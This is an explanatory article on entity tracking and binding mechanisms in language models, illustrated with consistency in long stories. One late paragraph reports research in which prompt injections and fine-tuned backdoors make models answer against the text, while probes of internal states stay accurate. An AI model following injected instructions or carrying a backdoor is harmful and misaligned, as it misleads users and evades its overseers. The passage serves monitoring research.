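# Entity and character tracking in language models and the consistency of long stories

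## Story consistency and how a model's internal workings are tested

A story is consistent when no passage contradicts an earlier one, meaning that the two cannot both be true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read and write stories of many thousands of words, and those stories sometimes contain contradictions. Some researchers measure how often models produce or overlook contradictions. Others study the models' internal workings to find the parts that link a character to a fact, retrieve that link later and change it when the story changes.

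A few invented lines show how much there is to keep straight:

> Ruth has green eyes, and her brother Daniel has brown eyes. On their first evening at the lake, Ruth locks the boathouse and puts the key in a teapot while Daniel watches. After he goes to bed, she moves the key to her coat. Before breakfast, she tells only their aunt Joan that she has sold the boathouse.

If the story runs for two hundred pages, Ruth's eyes have to stay green throughout, but the key can change places. It is in the teapot at nine in the evening and somewhere else by midnight. Ruth moving it is a state change, an event that makes an earlier fact no longer true, and the two locations are consistent as long as the move comes between them. The secret concerns what one person knows. Something is wrong if Daniel asks over lunch what the buyer paid, even though the story never says that he doesn't know about the sale.

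### Consistency and coherence

Consistency is one part of narrative coherence, which also covers cause, motive and structure. In 1980 the linguist Tanya Reinhart set three conditions for a coherent text, and *CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark for machine-generated text, adopts them. The sentences must connect formally, for instance through pronouns and connectives (cohesion); each must be logically compatible with those before it (consistency); and each must relate to the topic and the context (relevance).

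A text can be consistent and still fail to cohere. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reprints a passage in which two Danish fishmongers get into a fight, one of them turns out to have a cousin in prison and a wife who has lost her bathing cap, and the wife's car is double-parked. Each sentence mentions something from the one before and none contradicts another, but together they don't tell a story. A story can also cohere without being consistent, as when a tightly plotted thriller gives its detective brown eyes in chapter two and blue ones in chapter thirty.

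Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define contradiction formally, under the name of continuity error. Let F be the set of propositions that hold in a story f. A proposition φ in F is a continuity error if the rest of F implies that φ is false:

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Let φ be "Ruth's eyes are brown", from chapter nine. The remaining propositions include the opening line, which says her eyes are green, so they imply that φ is false. But the definition also applies to the opening line, since chapter nine implies that her eyes are not green. Logic alone does not determine which sentence is the mistake, and the convention is to choose the later one. The propositions also need times attached, because the key is in the teapot at nine and in the coat at midnight, and without the times these two true statements would contradict each other.

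Even the inference about eye colour relies on a premise that the story never states, that people's eyes do not change from green to brown. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition so that the derivation may also use a reader's beliefs, provided that those beliefs hold in the fiction. To find a contradiction in Daniel's question about the price, a reader must believe both that people do not ask the price of a sale they have not heard of and that Joan told no one about the sale. A generous reader can reject the second belief, which removes the contradiction. Contradictions thus range from clear ones to ones that readers may reasonably disagree about.

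Papers use different terms for these errors. Ahuja and colleagues treat continuity errors as one kind of plot hole, and they include out-of-character behaviour and impossible events among continuity errors because these break an established trait or setting. An unresolved storyline is also a plot hole, but it contradicts nothing. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, call a story "incoherent" when its vegetarian heroine orders a cheeseburger, which is a contradiction in the sense used above. They separate this conflict between trait and behaviour from conflicts between event and setting, such as a man dressing in faded jeans for a formal restaurant. General knowledge of restaurants helps a great deal in spotting the problem with the jeans, but only the story can establish that Mary is a vegetarian or that Ruth's eyes are green.

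Researchers who study creative writing are drawn to consistency because they can check it. Competent readers disagree about whether a scene is moving or an ending is earned, but a critic can check whether chapter nine gets a character's eye color wrong by comparing two passages. Researchers can also count contradictions, for instance per 10,000 words of story, and plant them by writing two versions of a story that differ only in one earlier fact. However, consistency is a narrow measure of a story's quality, since a story in which nothing happens can be perfectly consistent.

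Checking a story for consistency is also harder than it sounds. A novel of 5,000 sentences contains about 12.5 million pairs of sentences, and comparing every pair would still miss Daniel's question, because it doesn't conflict with any single sentence.

### Situation models, entity tracking and binding

Psychologists asked how people keep track of such things long before language models could write. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, until the early 1980s many of them thought that understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, shifted attention to what became known as the situation model, a reader's integrated mental representation of the state of affairs that the text describes. An example from the older literature shows the difference. Three turtles rest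 on a floating log, and a fish swims beneath them. Changing "them" to "it" changes the wording but not the arrangement. If the turtles rest beside the log, the same change puts the fish somewhere else.

In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader builds a small model of the current clause and merges it into an integrated model of everything read so far, a step they call updating. The reader connects the new event to the old ones along five dimensions: time, space, causation, intentionality and protagonist. When Ruth moves the key, the reader attaches "she" to the existing entry for Ruth, places the event after Daniel's bedtime, changes the location of the key and perhaps starts to wonder what Ruth intends. A contradiction is a clause that the reader cannot merge into the integrated model. Zwaan and Radvansky cite work in which readers slowed down when a character they knew to be a vegetarian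 ordered a hamburger several sentences later. In 1998, Zwaan and Radvansky knew of no research on how readers update the characteristics of a character or object when these change.

The distance between the two contradictory statements also matters. De Langis and colleagues distinguish local coherence, which links a sentence to the text immediately before it, from global coherence, which links it to earlier information that is no longer active in the reader's mind. The description of Ruth's eyes in chapter nine is a matter of global coherence.

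Whether a language model has anything like a situation model is a large open question. Researchers have made it manageable by studying one part of it, entity tracking, which means keeping track of characters and objects and how their states change through a text. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models*, observed that understanding a narrative requires keeping track of its participants, and that the language models of the day represented an entity only through the words that mentioned it. Their model kept a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and updated it at each new mention. The models in general use today have no such designated slot for each character. If they track characters, they do it through mechanisms that were learned in training and not designed, so researchers have to look for those mechanisms.

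Entity tracking requires binding, which means linking each entity to its own attribute and not to another entity's. A model that has registered only the names Ruth and Daniel and the colors green and brown from the opening line cannot tell who has which eye color. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that a model cannot have learned this link in training, because the text itself establishes it. The link must be somewhere in the temporary vectors that the model computes while it processes the text. Feng and Steinhardt propose that an entity and its attribute share an internal marker, called a binding ID.

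### Tokens, layers, the residual stream and attention heads

These models are transformers, a type of neural network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes part by part. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. A contradiction in a model's story therefore begins at a particular token. For example, after "Ruth looked up, her", the model gave the contradictory word "brown" enough probability for the program to pick it.

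Between input and output lies a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention block + output of the feed-forward block

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, where early layers add information that later layers read. Information stays there unless a layer removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If the text ends in "Ruth's eyes are", anything the model has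 retrieved about her eyes must be in the vector at "are" by the end of the last layer.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Ignoring some scaling, the output of one head at token i is

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all tokens j up to and including i

where x(j) is the residual stream at token j, W is a matrix fixed in training that determines what the head copies, and the weights a(i, j) add up to one. To get the weights, the head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token up to that point (no relation to the key in the teapot). The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head takes its information from and what information it takes are separable questions. A head might find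 the right token and copy something useless, or copy eye colours faithfully from the wrong person.

The sum runs only over the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at the first "Ruth" cannot contain information from "green", which comes later. Any link between the two has to be stored at "green" or a later token. Likewise, when Ruth moves the key to her coat, the vectors at the earlier sentence about the teapot cannot change. The old location remains as readable as before, and the model must somehow give precedence to the new one.

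### Probes

A residual stream is hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can read it by looking at it. Researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that extracts one piece of information from such vectors. To test whether a model represents where Ruth's key is, they would write many short stories in which people put keys in various places, run the model on them, save the vector at the last token of each story, and train the probe to predict the key's location. They would then test the probe on new stories, including the one about the teapot. If it outputs "coat" for that story, the vector contains the location in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

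A probe's high accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews objections to the method, including that a probe may have memorised its training examples. One check is to train a second probe on the same vectors with randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is a better guide than the first accuracy alone.

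A second, more fundamental objection is that the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe after the model, and separately from it, so its success shows only that the vectors correlate with the key's location. The residual stream could hold plenty of information that no later layer reads, so a model might encode "coat" in a form that the probe decodes perfectly and still write that Ruth reached into the teapot. The probe may also be detecting something that merely coincides with the location in these stories, such as the container that the text mentioned last.

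One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to delete the directions the probe relies on from the vectors and see whether the model's performance gets worse. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this test to Yanai Elazar and colleagues. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied it to small transformers that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order, a task where the right answer is fully known. Probes could read from the residual stream how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting that information did little harm to performance. The models did need attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, and further interventions suggested that the deleted directions play some part in steering that attention.

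### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers replace one of the model's internal vectors with one from a run on another text and see how the output changes. Some papers call this an interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes it as three runs on two texts, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives much the same procedure. For the example of Ruth's eyes, the test would go as follows.

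1. Write a second version of the story, identical except that Ruth's eyes are blue, and let both versions end with "Ruth's eyes are".
2. Run the model on the blue version and save its internal vectors.
3. Run it on the green version and note the probabilities of "green" and "blue".
4. Run it on the green version again, but at one layer and one token overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved from the same place in the blue version.
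5. Compare the probabilities with those of the unaltered run.

If the answer changes to "blue", the vector carried information that the model uses to name the colour. Repeating the procedure for every layer and token shows where patching changes the answer. Some of these results are trivial, because overwriting the vector at "green" before the first layer amounts to changing the word. If patching that token changes the answer in early layers but not in later ones, while patching the final token begins to change it, then the layers in between have moved the colour information to the final token, and the search for the responsible heads can start there. To test binding, the researchers must also ask about Daniel. If the model now says that his eyes are blue too, the vector carried the colour but not whose eyes it describes.

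The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying vectors from an intact text into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. These tests can give different results. Suppose the story mentions Ruth's green eyes twice and the model can take the colour from either place. Either vector is then sufficient, but spoiling only one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. This is a practical problem for patching long stories, which often repeat details. A similar problem arises in some models because they contain backup heads, which take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

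Researchers assemble such findings into circuits, which are small sets of connected model components that together produce a given behaviour. A hypothetical circuit for the location of the key could have two heads. At the word "coat", the first head reads "key" from earlier in the sentence and adds a mark to the vector at "coat" that amounts to "place of the key". At the end of a later sentence, "Ruth took the key from her", the second head finds the token with that mark and copies "coat" into the prediction. But the first head will have marked "teapot" in the same way a sentence earlier, so the second head now finds two matches. The circuit is adequate while nothing moves, but once the story contains a state change, it needs another part that gives more weight to the more recent mark or cancels the older one.

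To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers patch everything outside it with vectors from altered texts and check that the model still gives the right answer. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for the task on that kind of text, though a smaller set of components might also be. Patching traces the difference between two particular versions of a text, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that it supports no statement about how the model behaves on other material. If a circuit passes on four-line stories, researchers would still have to test it on long stories to learn whether it works there.

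## Linking a character to a fact: the binding ID experiments

Most of the evidence on binding comes from texts much shorter than any story. In most of their experiments, Feng and Steinhardt use what they call the capitals task, which has two sentences and a question. One sentence places Alice in the capital city of France, the other places Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the question asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to recall from its training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which is not binding, and find in the text that Thailand goes with Bob, which is.

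The idea of a binding ID originates in this work. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model answers in four steps:

1. For each pair of a name and a country, the model forms an abstract marker, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The marker does not depend on which name or country the pair contains.
2. The vector at "Alice" holds the name together with marker 0, and the vector at "Bob" holds the name together with marker 1.
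3. The vector at "France" likewise holds the country and marker 0, and the vector at "Thailand" the country and marker 1.
4. When the question names Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches Bob's.

They add that nothing else in these vectors affects the answer. In a simpler design, the vector at "Thailand" could contain the name "Bob" itself instead of a marker. Both designs would produce the right answer, so the answers alone are not enough to tell which one the model uses.

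### Replacing and moving the vectors

Activation patching can test whether the vectors at a country's token contain the person's name or only the country and a marker. Feng and Steinhardt ran a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta on two texts about different people and countries, and copied the vectors at one token, in all layers at once, from one text into the other. They held the vectors at all other tokens fixed so that the change could not spread. Suppose the other text opens with Carol in Peru, and the vectors at "Peru" replace those at "France". If these vectors contained Carol's name, Alice would now have no country. If they contain only "Peru" and marker 0, the model should place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok.

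The results followed the second pattern. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability: researchers can replace one country or one name without changing the text's other bindings. When they copied both the name and the country, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name. When asked about the old name, it gave the candidate cities roughly equal probability, as expected if no vector in the text still represents that person.

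Feng and Steinhardt also tested for "position independence", to check whether the marker was only a location and the model was pairing each name with the nearest country. LLaMA models apply a token's position only inside the attention blocks and do not write it to the residual stream, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. Matching by location would have reversed the answers, but moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving a country later in the text slightly raised its probability, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general preference for later text, and they correct for it by comparing each country's score with the median score for its position.

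Position independence means only that moving a vector does not change the marker it already contains. The model may still have assigned that marker by counting names from left to right.

### Adding and subtracting binding IDs

If a vector contains a name and a marker, the simplest way to combine them is addition. For a name e and a country a in pair number k, Feng and Steinhardt propose

vector at the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

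vector at the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the b terms are the binding ID. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be equal, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

Researchers cannot observe b_E(0) or b_E(1) separately, because every name's vector already contains the sum. They can, however, estimate the difference between the two:

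Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0) ≈ average of (vector at the second name − vector at the first name)

Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples. Across many texts, the same names appear in both first and second place, so their contributions cancel, leaving the difference between the markers. The same calculation on the countries gives Δ_A.

These differences allow a test by arithmetic. Adding Δ_E to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's gives

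Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) + Δ_E = f_E(Alice) + b_E(1)

Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) − Δ_E = f_E(Bob) + b_E(0)

Alice now has marker 1, which matches Thailand, so the model should answer that she lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. Swapping only the countries' markers should have the same effect. Swapping both sets gives Alice and France marker 1, and Bob and Thailand marker 0, so the model should give its original answers again. The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the original text.

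| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs swapped | Names' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| the second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Where accuracy was near zero, the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the edits had merely damaged the vectors, it would have guessed between the two cities and been right about half the time. Vectors of the same length in random directions had almost no effect, with accuracies between 0.97 and 1.00, so the effect depends on the particular direction.

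The altered bindings also carry over into further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the text states only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question adds facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 73 and 79 percent of these questions correctly for the first and second person. Swapping one side's markers reduced this to between 24 and 28 percent, and swapping both brought it back to 71 and 77 percent. The same arithmetic worked almost perfectly in another variation with two people called Carol, one from Italy and one from Japan, each with a hobby, so the marker can distinguish characters who share a name.

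Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the markers are specific to countries. They took texts with three people, erased the markers, and put in difference vectors estimated on the capitals task or on other tasks. Vectors from the capitals task brought accuracy to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.33. Vectors from texts that list all the names before all the countries brought it to 0.87, those from sentences about favourite foods to 0.80, and those from sentences about coloured shapes, where the entities are colours and not people, to 0.71. With no vector or a random one, accuracy stayed at chance. The model therefore seems to reuse one set of markers for different kinds of facts. In the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a family of research models, the swaps also worked better in larger models.

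In a 13-billion-parameter model, Feng and Steinhardt erased the markers of two pairs and added various mixtures of the original difference vectors. Most mixtures worked as markers as long as the two pairs received sufficiently different ones, so the markers do not form a fixed list of separate symbols. When the two mixtures were too similar, the model could not tell the pairs apart and its accuracy fell to about half. The experiment does not show how distinct the markers stay in a text with many entities, where order becomes less reliable and, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds, models also use other signals.

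### Binding IDs and order IDs

Feng and Steinhardt number their markers by the order of the pairs, which leaves open whether a marker is anything more than the order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the order directly. They define an order ID as an item's place among items of its kind, whether or not the text links it to anything. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes (such as "the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M") and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

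They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of their letters. The pattern also appeared in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the vector for the first box along it in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, the second object in the list. After two steps and again after three, it answered with the third object, the map. After four, it skipped the coat and answered with the string. Dai and colleagues explain such repeats and gaps by saying that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so two steps can land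 in the same range, or one step can jump over the next range. Across 1,000 texts for each of several kinds of sentence, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

The boxes' values along the direction track their order in the list more closely than their absolute position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of varying length in front of the list, every box moved to a later position, but the values still correlated strongly with the boxes' order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

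An order ID differs from a binding ID. Two items share a binding ID because the text links them, but the third box and the third object share an order ID even when the text doesn't link them. Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mention boxes and objects without linking them, for example by saying that an apple is in view and Box E is somewhere else. The values of boxes and objects along the direction still corresponded almost as closely as before. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, with at most a little information about which items belong together.

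In the capitals task the two markers always match, since the first country belongs to the first person and the second to the second. Swapping "binding IDs" in this task may therefore be the same as swapping order IDs. Dai and colleagues also tried lists in which several objects share a box, so that the fourth object might be in the second box. Objects still tended to lie closer to their own box along the direction than to other boxes. But boxes and objects came in the same overall sequence in these lists too, so this result does not distinguish the two markers either.

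Later work has tended to favour order as the basis for binding. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as a common finding that language models rely on order, independent of content, for binding. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that a model reaches a stated fact through an address that depends on when the text mentioned it, even if the question gives only a person's name. If so, changing the question from the first fact to the second should shift the model's vector in the same direction in every text, and swapping the two facts in the text should reverse the shift for the same pair of questions.

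A decisive test needs a text in which the two markers differ. Suppose a text introduces Ruth and Daniel as siblings, then says, "The latter has brown eyes. The former has green eyes." Brown is the first colour mentioned but belongs to the second person, so a model that matched order IDs would give Ruth brown eyes. To answer correctly, the model has to give "brown" Daniel's marker rather than the marker for the first colour. Researchers have run a test of this kind using a method that reads bindings directly from a model's vectors.

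### Reading bindings out as statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that output a list of statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each input text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

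The method first applies four simple probes to every token, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe outputs either a word from its category or nothing. For each country, food and occupation found, the method then picks the name whose vector has the greatest "binding similarity" to it and records the pair as a statement.

The similarity measure was the hard part, because the earlier arithmetic yields differences between markers without showing how a name's marker relates to that of its country. To find out, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding in two-person texts by moving both names' markers to the midpoint between them, and likewise the countries' markers. The model could then only guess. Next they considered small pushes, adding x to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same with y for the countries. Let F(x, y) be the average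 probability of the right answer after these pushes. F is 0.5 without any push, and it rises when x and y match in the way the model requires. The matrix of second derivatives

H = ∇x ∇y F(x, y)

records which directions on the name's side match which directions on the country's side. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions out of the 5,120 dimensions of the residual stream and measured similarity within them. Exchanging the contents of this small subspace between two names also exchanged the names' countries in the model's answers, so it holds information that the model uses. The exchange worked with three people as well, although the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

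Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on short template sentences, then tested them on harder texts. Another model had rewritten each set of facts as a story, in which Carol might live in the Italian countryside among apple orchards, and then translated the story into Spanish. The researchers compared the probes' list of statements with the true list, dividing the number of statements in both by the number in either. The probes scored within 10 percent of prompting the model about the text. These stories are the closest any of these experiments comes to fiction, and the result suggests that the markers are not limited to template sentences. Still, the probes can recognise only 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, and each story is a single paragraph about two people.

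The test with "the former" and "the latter" used these probes on short texts about two people and two countries. The probes got both countries right in 44 percent of the texts, compared with an expected 25 percent if binding were random and zero if it depended only on order. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required each person to have a different country, the success rate rose to 76 percent. The subspace therefore contains information about both order and who lives where, and order sometimes outweighs the rest.

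The model's own answers show some of the same weakness. Feng and colleagues tested sentences in which a remark about Bob's country interrupts one about Alice's. Their usual way of questioning the model failed badly, because the model tended to give "Alice" as both the first and the second name in the text. An order ID therefore seems to be the usual basis of a binding ID in simple lists, but the two are not the same. They would conflict in a story that introduces a brother and sister together and describes the brother first.

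Feng and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model's answer departs from the text. In one set, the text contained an instruction meant to divert the answer (a prompt injection). In another, fine-tuning had given the model a hidden tendency to answer wrongly (a backdoor). In both, the statements from the probes stayed closer to the text than the answers did. In a third set, the text gave the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against stereotype. The probes also made mistakes in the direction of the stereotype, though fewer than the model did when asked. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias affects both the binding and the later step that turns it into an answer.

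A contradiction in a story could therefore have two causes. A model that wrongly writes that Ruth has brown eyes may have linked the wrong colour to her, or it may have linked the right one and failed to use it. The experiments show that the second can happen when someone tries to mislead a model. They do not show how often it causes ordinary mistakes about characters in stories, because none of the wrong answers were mistakes of that kind.

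### How binding IDs arise in training

No one designed binding IDs, so some feature of the models or of their training must produce them. It is hard to find out which by studying large models, because retraining them dozens of times with one condition changed is impractical. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, instead trained small networks from scratch, most of them with the design of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer transformer from 2019. They use "symbolic mechanisms" to mean internal markers that represent a role regardless of which word fills it. Binding IDs are one example.

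In Li and Webb's binding task, the network receives a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must output "tall". The words stand for arbitrary tokens, which are paired anew in each sequence. To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb computed two average vectors at the final name, one over many sequences in which that name belonged to the first pair and one over sequences in which it belonged to the second. In a new sequence, they subtracted one average from the vector at the final name and added the other. If the network uses binding IDs, it should then output the other person's attribute. They call the share of cases in which this happens the flip rate. They computed the averages on half of the names and tested on the other half, so a flip could not depend on anything specific to a name.

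The flip rate depended on how varied the training data were. It was 23 percent with only five tokens and at or near 100 percent with larger vocabularies. It also fell from 100 percent to 44 percent when every token appeared in only one role in training, either as an entity or as an attribute. The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, also reached 100 percent.

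In a related task, the network had to continue a pattern such as "x y y" with new tokens. The standard network with a small vocabulary first reached high accuracy by relying on statistics of individual tokens, and developed the abstract markers only after much further training. Varied data make such shortcuts less useful, which is why variety might matter. Ordinary prose has a varied vocabulary, but it resembles the restricted condition in that a person's name is nearly always the thing described and "green" is nearly always a description. Li and Webb did not train on ordinary prose, so we cannot tell from their results how these two influences balance in a large model.

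Li and Webb also traced how the network finds its answer. Two attention heads in the first layer retrieve the marker for the name, and heads in several later layers retrieve the attribute. This resembles the sequence Feng and colleagues describe in a much larger model, which retrieves Bob's marker at around layer 15 of 40 and the matching country at around layer 30. However, Li and Webb define their marker by whether a pair comes first or second, so their results would look the same if the network used pure order IDs. They explain how a marker of this general kind arises but don't establish whether it is a pure order ID.

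### Direct binding and longer descriptions

Feng and Steinhardt found a task that works differently, even in models that use binding IDs. The model reads two lettered answer options, such as "A" for negative and "C" for positive, then a film review, and has to give the letter that fits the review. LLaMA could not handle having the options before the question, so they used an earlier 13-billion-parameter Tulu model.

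Feng and Steinhardt prepared two texts that list "Negative" first and "Positive" second but swap their letters. If the model used binding IDs, the vector at "Negative" would contain that word and marker 0 in both texts, so copying it from one text to the other would change nothing. But copying only the vectors at the last piece of the word, "ative", and at the space after it reversed the model's answers almost completely. These two tokens are the same in both texts, so the vectors must have contained the letter itself. They call this direct binding. In the story about the lake, it would mean that the vector at "green" contains "Ruth" rather than a marker that also appears at her name.

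None of these experiments shows which of the two designs a model uses in a long story, or whether it uses both. The difference could matter because a binding ID is useful only as long as the model can match it to the right person's marker, while a vector that contains Ruth's name is informative by itself unless the story has a second Ruth. All of the experiments also use short texts with at most seven pairs, in which no fact changes and no character knows less than another.

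The attributes are also nearly all single words. Feng and Steinhardt tried one task in which the attribute was a sentence of biography from which the model had to infer an occupation. Replacing the vectors at a person's name still had the expected effect. Replacing those at the biography did not, because they exchanged only its first token and the information was spread over many. One word can give a character's eye colour or the location of a key, but no single token conveys that Ruth keeps secrets from her brother, which a reader infers from the moved key and the unmentioned sale.

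## Finding one fact among many: three retrieval mechanisms

Matching items by their order is enough when a text links two people to two countries. A novel has dozens of characters with many attributes each, so a model writing a novel has to find the right fact among many similar ones. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested models on lists of up to 20 groups of linked items. Order was unreliable in the middle of these lists, and the models also relied on two other ways of finding the answer.

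Each test text is a list of short clauses followed by a question. "Ann loves ale" forms a group of two items, and "John performed rock music on the piano" forms a group of three. The question mentions every item in one group except the answer.

### The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms

Consider the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Before the model can answer, the vector at the last token must contain something that lets a later layer pick out "tea" from the four things people love. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

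- In the positional mechanism, the vector holds the place of Tim's group in the list, which is fourth, and the model retrieves the item from the fourth group.
- In the lexical mechanism, the vector holds "Tim", and the model retrieves the item linked to that name.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the vector holds a pointer to "tea" itself, and the model follows the pointer to that word in the text.

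Researchers had expected the positional mechanism because of the work on order IDs. The lexical mechanism resembles direct binding, because the vector at "tea" has to contain "Tim" and not just an abstract marker.

The reflexive mechanism exists because attention only runs from later tokens to earlier ones. It seems roundabout, since a model with a pointer to "tea" would appear to have the answer already, but the lexical mechanism does not work for every question. The lexical mechanism can answer "What does Tim love?" because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can copy the name into the vector at "tea". It cannot answer "Who loves tea?" because the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about the later word "tea".

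The model can still connect the two words at "tea", which comes after "Tim", by copying a pointer to "Tim" into the vector there. When the question mentions tea, the model fetches the pointer from the "tea" before the question, passes it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim". The order of the groups could in principle answer this question too, but the model needs the pointer where order is unreliable. Likewise, in the opening line of the story about the lake, the model can use a lexical search on "Ruth has green eyes" to find the colour of Ruth's eyes, but it needs a pointer to find out who has green eyes.

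### One patch with three possible results

In an ordinary run all three mechanisms lead to "tea", so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. To make the mechanisms lead to different answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on this text, saved the vector at the last token, and patched it into the run on the original text about Tim.

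| Mechanism | What the patched vector holds | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | nothing the model uses | tea |

Ann's group is second in the new text, and the second group in the original text contains jam. Ann loves ale in the original. The answer to the new question is "pie", which is what Pete loves in the original.

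In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the information needed for retrieval gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18. A patch after that point would copy a finished answer, so the researchers patched each model at the last layer before retrieval began.

The answer "pie" is still ambiguous, because the patched vector might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To find out which, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. After the same patch, the model did not answer "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, so the model can give an answer that is missing from the text. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had no target in the original text. When a lexical or reflexive pointer has no target, the model falls back on the positional mechanism.

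### Lists of 20 groups

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups and nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B did all ten tasks, which also included laboratory experiments, sports events and entries in a Python dictionary.

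When the patched vector came from a question about the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. The other models showed the same pattern, although in the Qwen family the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models.

In its place, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came between two other items. This is what one would expect if the reflexive mechanism exists to get around left-to-right attention.

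Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they became rarer with distance from the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. The model seems to locate the group only approximately, so it may pick a neighbouring one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar spread in a task where a sentence removes an object from a box. The removal also affected the scores for other boxes, depending on their position in the text. When the prompt included two worked examples, this effect of position mostly disappeared, so changing the prompt may change the mechanism.

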